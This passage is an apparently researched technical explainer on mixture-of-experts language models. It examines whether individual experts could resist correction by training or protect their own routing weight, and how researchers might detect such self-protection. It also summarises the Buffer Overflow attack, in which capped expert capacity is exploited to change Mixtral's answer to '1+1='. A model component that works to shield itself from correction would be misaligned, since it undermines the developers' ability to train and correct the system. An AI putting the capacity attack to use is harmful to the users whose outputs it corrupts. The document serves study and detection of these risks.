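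Lv and colleagues considered whether some experts might become "egoistic", with consistently larger activations than the rest. They tracked the average length of each expert's activations in models with 732 million parameters and eight experts per layer. After the very beginning of training, experts in the same layer had activations of similar length. Without a balancing loss, some experts in the middle and upper layers started with much lower activations but caught up during training. This design also spread its load more evenly than a conventional mixture in 11 of 12 layers when neither used a balancing loss.

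Inflation does not necessarily succeed, because the score gradient shortens an expert's vector on tokens where its output is worse than the blend, just as it would lower a router's score. Inflation only slows this correction, by a factor of about 5.5 in the example, because the product of the two coefficients falls from 0.25 to 0.045. In the experiment, ordinary training did not produce egoistic experts at this scale, but the experiment did not test an expert that had a reason to become egoistic.

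Self-selection meets two of the toy model's requirements that an ordinary layer does not: the expert has a signal related to its own coefficient, and gradients pass through that signal. The signal comes from the vector whose length sets the coefficient, because that vector also feeds the rest of the expert. In principle, the later matrices could make the output worse as the vector became shorter. But the signal is incomplete, since the coefficient also depends on the lengths of the other experts' vectors. Training would also change the matrices that make the output worse, along with the one that sets the length, and the rule in the toy model failed for this reason.

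Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, go further and remove the comparison between experts. An expert's coefficient is the length of its internal vector minus a trainable threshold *b<sub>i</sub>*, or zero if the result is negative:

$$g_i = \max\big(0,\ \lVert x A_i \rVert - b_i\big)$$

Since the coefficients no longer have to add up to one, an expert can gain weight without taking any from the others. The gradient on an active coefficient is *d · f<sub>i</sub>*, with no comparison to the blend, so the coefficient grows whenever more of the expert's output would lower the loss.

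This design can shield an inactive expert fairly completely. Below the threshold, the coefficient and its slope are both exactly zero, so the expert receives no gradient from either the task loss or the balancing loss. The balancing loss can only lower the coefficients of active experts. The training code weakens that loss when too few experts are active, but nothing raises the coefficient of an expert that is inactive on every input. Such an expert could become active again only if earlier layers changed the vectors it receives. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues start with thresholds near zero so that all experts take part early in training. At their largest size, about 0.8 billion parameters, the design reached a perplexity of 20.0, compared with 24.6 for a standard mixture. The largest self-selecting models that Lv and colleagues trained had 4 billion parameters, a small fraction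 of the size of DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3.

### What an expert can sense and influence

An expert in a DeepSeek-type layer does not meet several of the toy model's requirements. It receives the same vector *x* as the router but not the router's matrix, and the layer applies the coefficient only after the expert has produced its output. The bias is even harder to infer because it depends on counts over tens of millions of tokens and changes after every step, and *x* does not contain its current value. If an expert runs, the layer must have selected it, but this does not show by what margin.

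In Kimi K3, a routed expert may receive less information than the router. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the shared experts work on the full token vector, while the routed experts work on a compressed version. The full vector has 7,168 entries and the compressed version has 3,584. If the router uses the full vector, a routed expert cannot in general reproduce the router's calculation from the compressed version.

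A single expert also has limited means of making failure severe. It handles around 2% of tokens and shares each one with five or more other routed experts. DeepSeek-V4 also clamps part of each expert's internal activations to between −10 and 10 and caps another part at 10. DeepSeek introduced these clamps to suppress extreme values that destabilised training. They limit how large an expert's output can get for a given final matrix, but training could enlarge that matrix. A clamped unit passes no gradient to the parameters before it, though the final matrix still receives one.

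Muon also makes the requirement of slow-changing parameters harder to meet because it enlarges the steps in nearly flat directions within a matrix, so those directions offer less protection from change than under plain gradient descent.

An expert can influence routing mainly through the hidden state, the running set of vectors that every layer reads and adds to. In DeepSeek-V4 this state consists of four parallel vectors per token. Each sublayer reads a weighted blend of the four and writes its output back to each with a weight between 0 and 2. The model computes these weights partly from the hidden state. An expert in an early layer can therefore affect both which experts run later and how much a whole later layer contributes. If it pushed a later layer's write weights toward zero, that layer would have less influence on the output and would also receive less gradient.

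These weights are trainable and differentiable, so training also corrects an early expert for any harm it causes through them. A third set of weights mixes the four vectors between layers, and DeepSeek constrains this set so that mixing cannot amplify the state.

Ordinary training already produces unwanted feedback along this path. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the mixture layers, and found that routing seemed to make those values worse. Its remedy, Anticipatory Routing, chooses the experts for a batch using parameters from some steps earlier, while the rest of the computation uses the current ones. DeepSeek switches it on for a period after a jump and reports no loss of performance. During that period, a change in an expert's output cannot immediately change which experts run. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the remedy works.

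Some implementations cap how many tokens an expert may process, so one input can fill an expert's quota and displace another input in the same batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this to change Mixtral's answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1. They first had to add a cap, because Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, has none by default. Their attack came from outside the network, but an early component that steered many tokens toward one later expert could have a similar effect in a capped layer.

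All of this concerns training on fixed text, but DeepSeek-V4's final training stage uses text that the model generates itself. DeepSeek first trains separate teacher models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains a single model to match their probabilities on its own text. An expert in the single model therefore has some effect on the text that later trains it. But every other part of the network also affects that text, and training still moves the model toward the teachers' probabilities on whatever it produces.

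### Measurements on trained models

Experts that are balanced over the training data may be less balanced on narrower text. Lv and colleagues measured expert loads on short film reviews, in both their own design and a conventional mixture. With a balancing loss, the gap between the busiest and least busy of eight experts averaged about 12% of the tokens per layer in both, which is close to the 12.5% each expert would get under an equal split. Some experts are bound to be used rarely on some kinds of text, so an expert that looks idle in one test may be busy in another.

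Routing choices seem to settle early and then change slowly, though the evidence is indirect. Beam's schedule assumes that routing has mostly converged by the end of warm-up. Anticipatory Routing works with outdated parameters, which also suggests that the choices change little over the interval it uses.

In the clearest intervention on released models, a set of preliminary tests, Lv and colleagues removed the routers from Mixtral 8×7B and Phi-3.5-MoE and selected experts by the size of their activations instead. They tried measuring the activations at five different points inside the expert. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, changed as follows.

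| | With the router | Best of five measurement points | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 78.2% | 38.0% | 27.9% |

Lv and colleagues take this as a sign that experts "know" what they can handle. For Mixtral, the activations seem to contain much of the information the router uses. But the comparison did not test randomly chosen experts, so the small loss could also mean that Mixtral's experts are largely interchangeable. In Phi-3.5-MoE, activation size was a poor guide to the right expert. Even in Mixtral, a link between activation size and competence would not give an expert any control over routing, because the original router does not use those activations.

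Load figures can also look normal when experts do nothing useful, as in the models of Jin and colleagues whose lower-layer experts shrank almost to nothing. To find rarely used or useless experts in a finished model, researchers have to combine counts of how often each expert is used on varied text with the experts' coefficients, the size of their outputs and the effect of switching them off.

Usage counts provide little evidence of strategy because they don't show how an expert came to be used. A released model is also a single snapshot, so it doesn't show which parameters resisted change during training. Researchers would need a series of saved checkpoints to see that.

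In released models with an ordinary router, the coefficient is not an input to the expert, so only later layers can respond to the mixing weights. Researchers can test for such a response by changing an earlier coefficient and measuring the effect on later layers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) shows that such work is practical at scale by recording the read and write weights at 86 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and intervening on them while the model runs.

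A later component would suggest self-protection if it damaged the output only when a particular expert lost weight, even if a better expert took over, and kept doing so through further training. A rise in the loss after a change to the mix of experts would not by itself indicate self-protection, because later layers have learned to work with the usual mix and almost any disturbance makes them perform worse.
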